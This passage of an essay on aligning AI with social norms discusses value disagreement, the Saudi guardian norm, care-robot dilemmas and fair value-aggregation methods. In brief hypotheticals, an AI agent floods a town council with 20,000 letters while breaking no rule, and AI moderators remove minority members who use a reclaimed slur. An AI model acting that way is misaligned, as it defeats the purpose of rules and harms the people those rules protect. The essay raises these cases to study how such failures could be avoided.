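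This arrangement works only if such an institution exists and people follow its decisions. Until 2011, Saudi law required a woman to have a guardian's permission to work, and Bursztyn and colleagues note that many firms kept asking for it afterwards. An agent that learned from the law would then have disagreed with one that learned from those firms about whether a woman needed permission.

*Full-Stack Alignment* addresses how to tell whether a change in norms is an improvement. It argues that a bare list of preferences cannot distinguish the rejection of slavery from an arbitrary change of taste, because the list leaves out people's reasons. The tests it discusses include whether a new norm lets a group reach better outcomes more reliably, and whether a new value corrects an error or omission in an old one.

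In one method, a language model first interviewed participants about questions such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. It asked what they would pay attention to in making such a choice. Some who began by citing the Bible went on to mention whether she could talk to trusted, more experienced people. Participants then judged which values would make someone wiser in that situation, and the researchers combined the judgments into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered both the process and its result fair, even if their own value had not won.

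That is good evidence that people with opposed views can accept the procedure, though it does not show that the winning values were better. The tests also depend on individuals, because a better outcome has to be better for somebody, and so do the interviews, because the interviewer collects reasons from one person at a time.

### Groups with different rules

Some disagreements need no resolution because each group can keep to its own standards. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) starts from the premise that appropriate behaviour depends on the setting. For example, jokes that suit a comedy-writing assistant may not suit one that handles complaints. Keeping separate standards becomes difficult when two groups' rules apply to the same act.

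Suppose the care home serves sherry on Sundays, and a resident whose family belongs to a religious community that forbids alcohol asks the robot for a glass. The robot may have inferred both norms perfectly and still be unable to determine whether to serve her.

Hadfield and colleagues answer that larger institutions decide what smaller groups may regulate. In the United States, a religious group may shun members for dressing immodestly, but it may not physically abuse children. The care home might similarly have a rule that families cannot decide what adult residents drink. That would settle the matter, but the robot would still have to find out what the resident herself wants. Many other norms, including those about consent and privacy, also require a robot to find out what people want.

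Another answer, from *Beyond Preferences*, is that people need a shared standard only where one person's AI system places a substantial burden on others. Where it doesn't, each person can use a system that follows their own goals. The sherry doesn't bother the other residents, but a cigar in the common room would. To apply this test, somebody has to estimate how much the smoke would bother each resident.

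Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare letting the people affected set the shared standard with deferring to experts on ethics. A simple majority could approve a rule that lets 60% of a group exploit the other 40%. Requiring everyone to agree would protect the minority but let anyone block a reform, including those who benefit from the existing rule. Experts might recognise the exploitation, but they would need to know how the rule affects the people who live under it.

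### Rules that assume human limits

Many norms work only because human abilities are limited, as a reader of Rohin Shah's 2019 post warned. They can fail when an AI does something permitted far more often than a person could. Suppose a town lets anybody write to its council about a planning decision. A letter takes an hour to write, so the council can infer from 200 letters that many residents care. An AI agent could write 20,000 different, polite letters in an afternoon. It would break no rule, but the council could no longer learn anything from the number of letters it received.

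One reply is that AI systems will mostly help people in existing roles for some time, so lawmakers can extend existing rules step by step. For instance, the council could accept one letter per resident. This is reasonable if change is gradual and someone notices each gap in the rules early enough to fix it.

Universalization might let the agent notice the gap itself. If a thousand agents each sent 20,000 letters, the council would receive 20 million and could read almost none of them. A person who imagines this can see that it would defeat her own purpose in writing. She doesn't need to know much about anyone else's preferences, so universalization looks like a way to avoid modelling individuals.

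Asking "would I mind if everyone did this?" is less of a shortcut for a machine, whose interests may differ from a person's. A care robot doesn't watch television, so it would find no objection to everyone walking in front of the screen. It has to work out whether the residents would mind, which requires some idea of what they enjoy.

The purpose of a rule matters in the same way when the wording is too broad. *Full-Stack Alignment* gives the example of AI moderators that enforce a ban on slurs by removing members of a minority who have reclaimed a slur. It proposes asking whether the people involved could justify that enforcement to one another. The moderator could also consider several readings of the rule, such as a ban on the word and a ban on using it to demean someone, and consult a person when the readings conflict. Either way, someone has to judge whether the word demeaned anybody,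 which depends on who used it and how the people it refers to understood it.

An agent can do much of this without a full account of what everybody wants. In Riyadh, one anonymous answer from each man in the room was enough to correct the others' mistake. That is far less information than researchers collected in the two-hour interviews used to simulate individual Americans. But Bursztyn and colleagues chose their question because they already suspected that the visible norm was misleading. An agent that only watched would have had little reason to ask it, because few wives worked outside the home and many men said they rarely discussed the subject.
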